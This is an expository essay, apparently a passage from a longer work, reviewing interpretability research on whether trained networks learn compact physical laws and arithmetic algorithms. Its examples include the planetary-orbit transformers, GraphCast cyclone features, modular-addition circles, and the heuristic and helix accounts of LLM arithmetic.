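Newton's law makes force a simple function of the state. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what rule its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas could contain the distance r and the masses m₁ and m₂, combined by addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples:

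| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas contains both masses, and three don't contain the distance. Either the second or the fifth is nearly constant, because one of the two masses belongs to a planet, and the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

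Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, their appendix says that the samples were drawn at random from one test set and that one fine-tuned network made the predictions, so the same function produced the predictions in every sample. The five formulas more likely differ because no short formula in r, m₁ and m₂ fits those predictions well, so the search fitted accidental patterns in each sample.

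This is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law, because the same search recovered the correct law from an oracle's predictions in all five samples. The oracle made those predictions without being given the law. It only averaged the known forces for the two most similar states, which was enough because it had the right variables.

The orbits alone don't contain all the information the network needs to predict the force. A planet's own mass cancels from its equation of motion, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path under different forces. The researchers partly compensated for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In the experiment on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces along each orbit to remove the effect of the masses, but the predictions were still poor. When they trained another network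 on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals both masses, symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁e^(−r).

Three language models released in 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on most of a smaller version of the test. The prompt gave them 450 positions along an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of those positions, without saying that these values were forces. Such models can recite Newton's law, so being able to state a law doesn't guarantee recognising when it applies.

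### How tokens hide distances

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the original experiment's setup. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which positions are close together.

To test how well the network released by Vafa's team had learned the bins' positions, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, with the weights chosen to match a known quantity as closely as possible. The best probe matched the bins' true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. The network had learned roughly where the bins were, but in the probe's coordinates a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network will have trouble calculating a force that depends on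 them.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, the error of this map followed a simple formula, where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the map improved much more slowly at the largest amounts of data.

The bins also hide the effect of gravity more directly. From one weekly step to the next, the Sun's pull changes Earth's displacement by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin. For Neptune, which is 30 times further from the Sun, the change is about 900 times smaller. With weekly observations, a network can't detect the force on Neptune from a few tokens and needs a long stretch of the orbit.

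Vafa and colleagues also tried giving the network coordinates as continuous numbers, but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that with continuous coordinates, small errors built up as the network based each prediction on its earlier ones, until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens for every amount of data they tested.

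### Two positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, linear probes could only partly recover the force from inside a network given the last 100 positions, with an R² of about 0.9 for the force's strength and components. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999.

Two positions are enough because Newton's equation is of second order: it gives the acceleration, which is the rate of change of velocity. If Δt is the time between observations, the equation for a planet at position xᵢ becomes approximately

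xᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² xᵢ/|xᵢ|³

where M is the mass of the star. The last two positions show how fast the planet is moving, and the latest one determines the force. For example, take GM = 1, Δt = 0.2 and a planet on a circle of radius 1 that has just moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). The formula predicts that it will move to (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Earlier positions would add nothing, which is the counterpart in time of the locality that shortens physical laws.

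The network given 100 positions instead encoded the length and width of the planet's elliptical orbit, and a vector that points towards the closest approach to the star and shows how elongated the ellipse is. Linear probes for these quantities had an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 in the network given two positions. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Networks became steadily more Keplerian as the researchers gave them more past positions.

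The Keplerian network may therefore have learned a compact law that Vafa and colleagues weren't looking for. A planet alone with its star follows the same ellipse forever, so the ellipse and the planet's current place on it determine all its later positions. Vafa's team produced their training orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Newton's law is more general because it also covers planets that pull on one another, whose paths aren't exact ellipses. But the training data contained no such planets, so learning the more general law would not have improved the network's predictions.

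The Keplerian network also predicted orbits better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. If each coordinate is off by about 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7, while the planet on the circle above has a speed of only 1. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out much of this noise. So training that rewards only accurate prediction favours the Keplerian solution here, and the researchers got Newton's force by withholding useful information from the network.

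This solution also depends on every simulated star having the same mass, whereas the stars in the original experiment ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun. If the mass is unknown, two positions still give the velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so the network needs at least a third. Assumptions can also be built into the network itself. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion.

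Liu and colleagues identified both kinds of network with linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe. It is therefore unknown whether their Newtonian network would apply the force to a new task, or whether the original network failed the inductive bias probe because it had learned ellipses. A network that fails a test for Newton's variables may still have learned another compact law.

### Information that is present and information that is used

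A linear probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. If the star's mass is fixed, the last two positions determine both the force and the ellipse, so a network that keeps those positions has enough information for either method. The probes only compare how easily each quantity can be read from the activations.

The force that probes can read from the network isn't enough to predict the planet's next position, either. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, a planet on the tightest and most elongated orbit allowed comes within 0.1 of the star, where its acceleration is 100. But it spends so little time there that its average acceleration over the steps before and after is only about 19. A prediction based only on the force at that point would badly misplace the planet, so the network must do further calculations that the probes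 didn't identify.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had already looked for ways to tell which method a network uses. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the position x and velocity v of a weight on a spring. If the weight oscillates at frequency ω without friction, an exact calculation for a time step Δt is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ cos(ωΔt) + (vₙ/ω) sin(ωΔt)

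vₙ₊₁ = vₙ cos(ωΔt) − ωxₙ sin(ωΔt)

The four coefficients form a table called the matrix exponential, and the same table works at every step. A network could instead use a Taylor expansion, which replaces the sines and cosines with a few powers of Δt, or a multistep method, which combines several earlier observations. Both are accurate only for short steps. For a step of half a cycle, the cosine is −1, but a third-order Taylor expansion gives −3.9.

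The researchers set four criteria for deciding that a network uses a method. A probe should be able to read the method's coefficients from the network, and networks that encode them better should predict better. The coefficients should also explain most of the variation in some layer's internal numbers. Finally, replacing those numbers with ones calculated from the coefficients should leave the network able to predict, and altering the coefficients should change its predictions accordingly.

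| Result without friction | Multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for reading the coefficients | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of internal variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion, and its replacements were the most successful by a factor of about ten. Guessing is easy to beat, because it means always predicting the average. But changing the time step in the replaced numbers also made the networks predict as if the step had changed, which is stronger evidence that they use the matrix exponential.

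The networks probably didn't use the other two methods, even though probes could partly recover those methods' coefficients. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probes recovered the other methods' coefficients about as well as they did in the real networks. A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.67 for one method's coefficients even when the activations come from a different method.

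The evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction. The best R² for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and the method accounted for at most 16 per cent of the variation in any layer. Friction adds only one term to the equation, so a small change to a physical system can make it much harder to identify what a network computes.

### A formula for atomic nuclei

In another study from 2024, the network's internal numbers led to a new formula. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on measurements of 3,363 atomic nuclei. A network received the number of protons Z and the number of neutrons N, and predicted properties such as the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Physicists have an approximate formula for it:

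E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

Here A = N + Z, and the coefficients a₁ to a₄ come from experiments. The first term grows with the size of the nucleus, and δ depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

As with the bins for planetary positions, each possible value of Z and N began as a separate token. Training arranged these tokens in numerical order along a helix, with even and odd numbers apart. All the networks fitted the training nuclei very well, but those with more orderly arrangements, which have a simpler description, predicted unseen nuclei better.

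Kitouni and colleagues then examined the last layer before the output. Its main pattern closely resembled the first term of the formula, and a weaker one resembled δ. Another had a staircase shape, which the formula lacks but a more detailed theory, the nuclear shell model, predicts. They selected these matches from many patterns by similarity, so the matches don't prove that the network calculates the terms separately. They also stretched the helix itself, which shifted the predicted energies much as changing the first term would.

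Symbolic regression on these internal patterns produced a formula that was more accurate than the physicists' but harder to interpret. Symbolic regression on the measurements themselves worked less well. The network had evidently learned variables that make a short formula easier to find. The planetary network did not provide such variables when Vafa and colleagues analysed its predicted forces.

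### Hurricanes in a weather model

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about larger networks. *Physics Steering* (2025) tests Walrus, a network trained on physical simulations, by taking the difference in its internal numbers between two kinds of flow and adding it during another simulation. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes a similar test on networks that generate video. For a scene with a ball rolling left, the test shifts the internal numbers in the direction associated with rolling right. If the ball changes direction, the network uses that information about its motion. Left or right was the simplest quantity for which this method found a usable direction in the internal numbers.

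The most detailed results concern GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with 36.7 million weights that predicts the weather six hours ahead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined the 512 numbers that GraphCast stores at each of 40,962 points around the globe. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of 512 numbers as a sum of at most 32 features from a list of 4,096.

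One of these features was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cyclone points it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Two others followed the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. Some features depended on GraphCast's grid and often had nothing to do with the weather. The laws of air flow are the same at every point, so the network doesn't fully share their symmetry.

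MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening the feature produced a stronger hurricane, and weakening it a weaker one. In a real hurricane, wind and pressure have to balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the eye, for example, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure slope about 20 per cent steeper. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure changed together and stayed in balance. A 50 per cent increase in the feature produced a runaway, unphysical storm.

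This shows that GraphCast uses the feature and that the feature affects wind and pressure together, but not that GraphCast contains the equation. GraphCast could have learned case by case which winds go with which pressures, because the balance approximately holds in the hurricanes it trained on. MacMillan and Ouellette also point out that later layers may have made the altered state more realistic.

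GraphCast's description of a cyclone is spread over many features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones. By a measure that gives more weight to stronger matches, position was spread over the equivalent of about 18 features, the pressure pattern over about 60 and intensity over about 700. Five separately trained autoencoders produced different features, though the overall arrangement was similar. In the second half of GraphCast's 16 layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position matched its position six hours later even better. The forecast seems to take shape gradually from layer to layer, but the comparison doesn't show what rule each layer uses to move the cyclone forward.

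## What networks that do arithmetic have learned

Arithmetic is a cleaner test than planetary orbits. The data contain no noise, and the exact rule can be written in a few lines and applies to every example. If training tends to find short mechanisms where they exist, a network that has learned to add should contain one.

### Adding on a circle

The simplest version is addition modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of the prime, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

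The networks soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on unseen pairs, because at first they had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how a trained network gets its answers. It places each number a on a circle, at the point

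(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number that sets the angle between consecutive numbers. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The network finds the point for a + b by multiplying and adding coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

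This is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. The network therefore needs no separate step to compute the remainder.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1, is small enough to do by hand. Consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 5 at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 at (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.223 × 0.901 − 0.975 × 0.434, or −0.22, and the second gives 0.975 × 0.901 + 0.223 × 0.434, or 0.975. These are the coordinates of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.62, and the other four numbers get negative scores.

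With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the points next to it score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

This mechanism has a short description for two of the same reasons that physical laws do. It has a symmetry, since raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and it only needs to multiply two quantities at a time. Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons closely follow such second-degree formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single circle.

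They also tested whether the network depends on the five circles. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of possible circles slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five score formulas explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Replacing the real outputs with this sum lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that what the formulas leave out is mostly noise.

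The network has about 226,000 weights, and a table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits. Describing the algorithm takes three formulas, five values of k and a strength for each circle. For another simple architecture, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives formulas for weights that solve the task, so a programmer could write such a network without training it. Lillicrap and Kording wanted a language that would let programmers do the same for image recognition.

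However, the networks grokked only when training penalised large weights. Training was already building the circles while the networks still relied on memorised answers, and the penalty later removed the memorised part.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Other training runs produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the method above the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, which attention can do. When attention was fixed so that it no longer responded to the input, the network still put the numbers on circles but added them by a different method, which the researchers named the Pizza.

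The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket is a direction that depends only on a + b, while the factor in front sets the distance from the centre and can flip the direction. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to find which line a midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. This requires absolute values, rather than products, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values exactly.

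This method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Different values of k put different pairs opposite each other, so a network can use other circles for pairs that one circle handles poorly. With only one circle left, the network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent. After the researchers isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

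Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used more complicated methods. Knowing a short rule for the data therefore isn't enough to predict which short mechanism a network will learn, and an explanation that fits one network may be wrong for another.

The Pizza networks also show how an algorithm can look like a rule of thumb. Someone who studied a single circle would find a procedure that gives the right answer for a third of the inputs and fails on the rest. To see that the circles are imperfect copies of one method, they would need the formula that all the circles share.

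### Ordinary sums in language models

These small networks had nothing else to learn, and they are simple enough that researchers can prove facts about some of them or rewrite them as programs. Even ordinary addition gives less uniform results. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers trained on multi-digit addition process digits in parallel streams, using different algorithms for different positions. The method taught in schools is shorter because it uses the same rule in every column.

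Language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether these models use an algorithm or recall memorised answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300. Each answer was a single token, so the models couldn't write out any working.

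They first looked for the components that matter, using activation patching. Suppose the prompt is "226 − 68 =", for which the answer is 158. The researchers run the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the output of every component. Then they run it on "226 − 68 =", but swap in the recorded output of one component. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries information that the answer depends on. They measured the effect as

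E = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the swap and P* the same probability afterwards. If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 1 to 3 per cent and lowers that of 158 from 80 to 40 per cent, E is ½ (2 + 1), or 1.5.

In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, had a large effect on arithmetic. They copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the model then produced the answer, which a linear probe could read from layer 16 onwards.

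The components that carry out a task form a circuit. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, meaning the share of the model's behaviour it reproduces, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic prompts. Let s be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The faithfulness is

F = (s with only the circuit intact − s with nothing intact) / (1 − s with nothing intact)

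The circuit reached 0.96 on average across the four operators. This figure measures how high the correct answer scores, not how often it ranks first. By itself, the result is weak evidence about compactness, because the circuit leaves out most of the attention heads but keeps every layer of neurons.

The next step reduced the circuit much further, to about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the 16 later layers, which was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operator.

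### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers. Many responded to simple patterns, which the researchers sorted into five families:

| Family | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Remainder of 2 after division by 5 |
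| Pattern | The digits match a template | Result has 5 as its middle digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | 47 − 47 |
| Multiple results (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron that responds to both numbers typically also raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. Several patterns together can identify the answer, though no single one does. For example, of the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those only 158 has a middle digit of 5. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

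An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one named heuristic. The standard was loose, since only 60 per cent of the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly had to fit the heuristic. The researchers had also chosen the families of heuristics by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this builds in human ideas of what a pattern is.

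Their ablation tests are better evidence because they show that the labels predict the effect of switching neurons off. The researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic and tested prompts that the model had answered correctly. On prompts that fitted the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on prompts that didn't fit. In a second test, they switched off a different set of neurons for each prompt, chosen only from the heuristics that its numbers and answer fitted. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels.

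The mechanism also makes mistakes that an exact algorithm wouldn't. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications, and GPT-J got only 23 per cent of additions right. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong fitted more heuristics on average, but the neurons for those heuristics raised the correct answer's score slightly less. Some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their pattern, and others respond but barely raise the correct answer's score.

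The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, as the circles replaced memorised answers in the small networks. They used copies of Pythia that its developers had released from different stages of training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already depended on heuristic neurons, and the final set formed gradually from there. The researchers found no sign of grokking or of a competing mechanism.

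### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for two of the same models and a later version of Llama. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent each number a by roughly

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

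The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the number itself and two for each of the four periods T. The matrix C maps these nine entries to the thousands of numbers that the model uses at each token. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, like a spiral staircase, and here the line is combined with four circles.

To check that the models use this shape, the researchers replaced a number's real representation with the fitted helix. In GPT-J, restoring the real representation in an otherwise altered prompt raised the score of the correct sum by 8.34. Using the helix instead raised it by 7.21, and using a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the representation did about as much damage as removing the whole representation.

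The circles allow addition by rotation. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, the last digits 6 and 9 give 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 5. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, the position of 95. The larger period could give the whole answer alone, but an error of two degrees would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are ten times further apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because reading an answer off a single line would be much less accurate.

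The researchers traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the rotation itself. They suspect the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, and note that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. The evidence for a helix of a + b was weaker in the Llama model.

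### Approximate size and exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers using two parallel paths. One adds approximate values and arrives at about 92. The other has a feature that responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it favours answers that end in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

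This combination is exact as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. The second path needs a table with only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, while a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. The second path never carries a digit because the approximate path supplies the tens.

As *Circuit Tracing* explains, the researchers traced these steps through a replacement model, in which simpler components trained to imitate the original model's neuron layers take the place of those layers. The replacement could divide the work into features differently from the original, so we can't infer from the table of last digits that the original looks these sums up instead of calculating them.

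### Two descriptions of the same neurons

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The approximate path needs a number's rough size, which the helix encodes in its line and its circle of period 100. The exact path needs the last digit, which the helix encodes as a position on its circle of period 10.

The heuristics fit in too. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input of each important neuron in GPT-J as a line plus waves in a, b and a + b. Consider a neuron that responds only when

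cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) > 0.9

The cosine is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds exactly to sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a pattern heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the helix for a + b. Both would be right, since the first describes which inputs activate the neuron and the second describes how the neuron recognises them.

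The label also leaves out the hard part, which is computing the answer. A neuron can't detect that a sum ends in 5 until something has added the last digits. A rule like "favour 158 if the answer is between 150 and 180" can apply only after the network has done most of the arithmetic. The rotation account would fill this gap if anyone could show how the rotation works.

Not every heuristic comes from the helix. One of the subtraction neurons in Llama3-8B responds when the result is divisible by 8. The helix's four circles all repeat every 100 numbers, so they can't distinguish 8 from 108, which isn't divisible by 8. Its line does differ between the two, but a line can't pick out every eighth number. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that the waves earlier work found in number representations are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix did better on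 addition than a simple summary of the same data with no assumed shape, but that it was less successful for multiplying by 1.5 and for division than for addition.

So the two studies probably describe the same mechanism for adding two-digit numbers, but at different levels. The bag of heuristics is still the better-supported account of multiplication and division.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

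A study from June 2026 extends the question to a task with an equally short exact rule. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units, the sign of

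M = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

gives the answer. In this example, with logarithms to base 10, M is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models were accurate when M was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. The researchers then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, M explained only 2 per cent of the variation in this preference. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per cent.

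The low figure is evidence that the model doesn't apply the exact rule reliably, even though M can vary only a little so close to zero. If the model always preferred the right answer by a fixed amount, M would still explain about 75 per cent of the variation, assuming values are spread evenly over this range.

The researchers also found parts of the model's activations that correspond to the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units. When they replaced these parts with ones from other prompts, the answers tended to change as predicted. Doing the same for the two lengths on a common scale had a weaker effect, which suggests that the model doesn't convert both lengths before comparing them.

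But this experiment can't distinguish a heuristic from an algorithm. Adding the difference in numbers to the difference in units gives M, so a model that tracked both accurately would always be right. Only the model's errors and the success of the crude cues show that it combines the two differences roughly. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism.

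A version of the model that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly. A language model can therefore follow an exact procedure in its written reasoning even if its immediate answers depend on crude cues. All the language model studies described here examine immediate answers.

### Telling a redundant algorithm from a bag of heuristics

A model that adds with several imperfect copies of one method could look much like a model with thousands of separate rules. In both, many neurons contribute to each answer, and removing a few does limited damage.

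Testing a model on new inputs can help distinguish an algorithm from a set of separate rules, because an algorithm should keep working on inputs the rules don't cover. The small networks passed this test for new pairs of numbers, but they would fail it for new numbers. A network trained modulo 113 has no point on its circles for 114, so even a clean algorithm may not extrapolate. The evidence from language models is ambiguous for similar reasons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums right with numbers up to 99, compared with 23 per cent with numbers up to 300 in the earlier study, but only Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompts included instructions. They also found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it doesn't process all numbers the same way.

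A better test would withhold certain combinations of familiar numbers from training, as Nanda and colleagues did. For a large language model, that would mean removing those sums from the training text.

Another clue is whether different operators share parts. On a circle, subtraction is rotation in the opposite direction, so an algorithm could reuse nearly everything it needs for addition. On average, two operators appear to share about 70 per cent of their important neurons, compared with about 1.5 per cent for two random sets of the same size. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator are unique, but this figure appears to come from a measure that divides the neurons two operators share by all the neurons that either uses. That measure averaged 54 per cent, which for two sets of 3,200 neurons means about 2,240 in common, or 70 per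 cent of each set.

The operators therefore share far more than the 45 per cent figure suggests. But the common neurons may only turn a finished result into a token, a step every operator needs. They would count as parts of one algorithm only if they did the same job for both operators in the calculation itself.

The most direct test is whether the list of rules can be compressed. If ten neurons respond to sums ending in 0 through 9, one for each digit, a single formula with one adjustable number can replace ten separate heuristics. Ranges such as 150 to 180 and 240 to 270 need separate entries unless some pattern determines where they begin and end.

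Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula describes the input of each neuron with 27 numbers instead of 4,096 weights, about 150 times fewer, and it retained roughly 75 per cent of the performance of the real inputs. But GPT-J needed 4,587 such neurons to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. Describing all their inputs would take roughly 124,000 numbers, or 2 million bits at sixteen bits each, without including their effects on the output, whereas a table of all 10,000 sums takes only 76,000 bits.

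So this description is much shorter than the weights but 26 times longer than the list of answers. If GPT-J uses a redundant algorithm, most of the 124,000 numbers should follow from a short rule, or replacing them with random numbers that have the same averages should leave the answers unchanged. If it uses a bag of heuristics, that replacement would ruin its arithmetic.

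## How short a faithful explanation of a trained network can be made

Counting the numbers in a description, as with GPT-J's addition neurons, measures its length but not how well it accounts for the network's answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that measures both in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Better understanding can allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

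### Proving that a network finds the largest number

The researchers trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no layers of neurons and 8,320 weights. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run a network on all of them. Across 151 networks trained from different random seeds, accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent.

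All the networks work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a score and divides its attention in proportion to e^score. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number grows by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. With the input 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets 53 per cent of the attention, while with 10, 20, 30, 41 it gets nearly all of it. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

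That account takes one paragraph, and the proofs measure how much of the networks' accuracy follows from it. Each proof includes a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any network of this design. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

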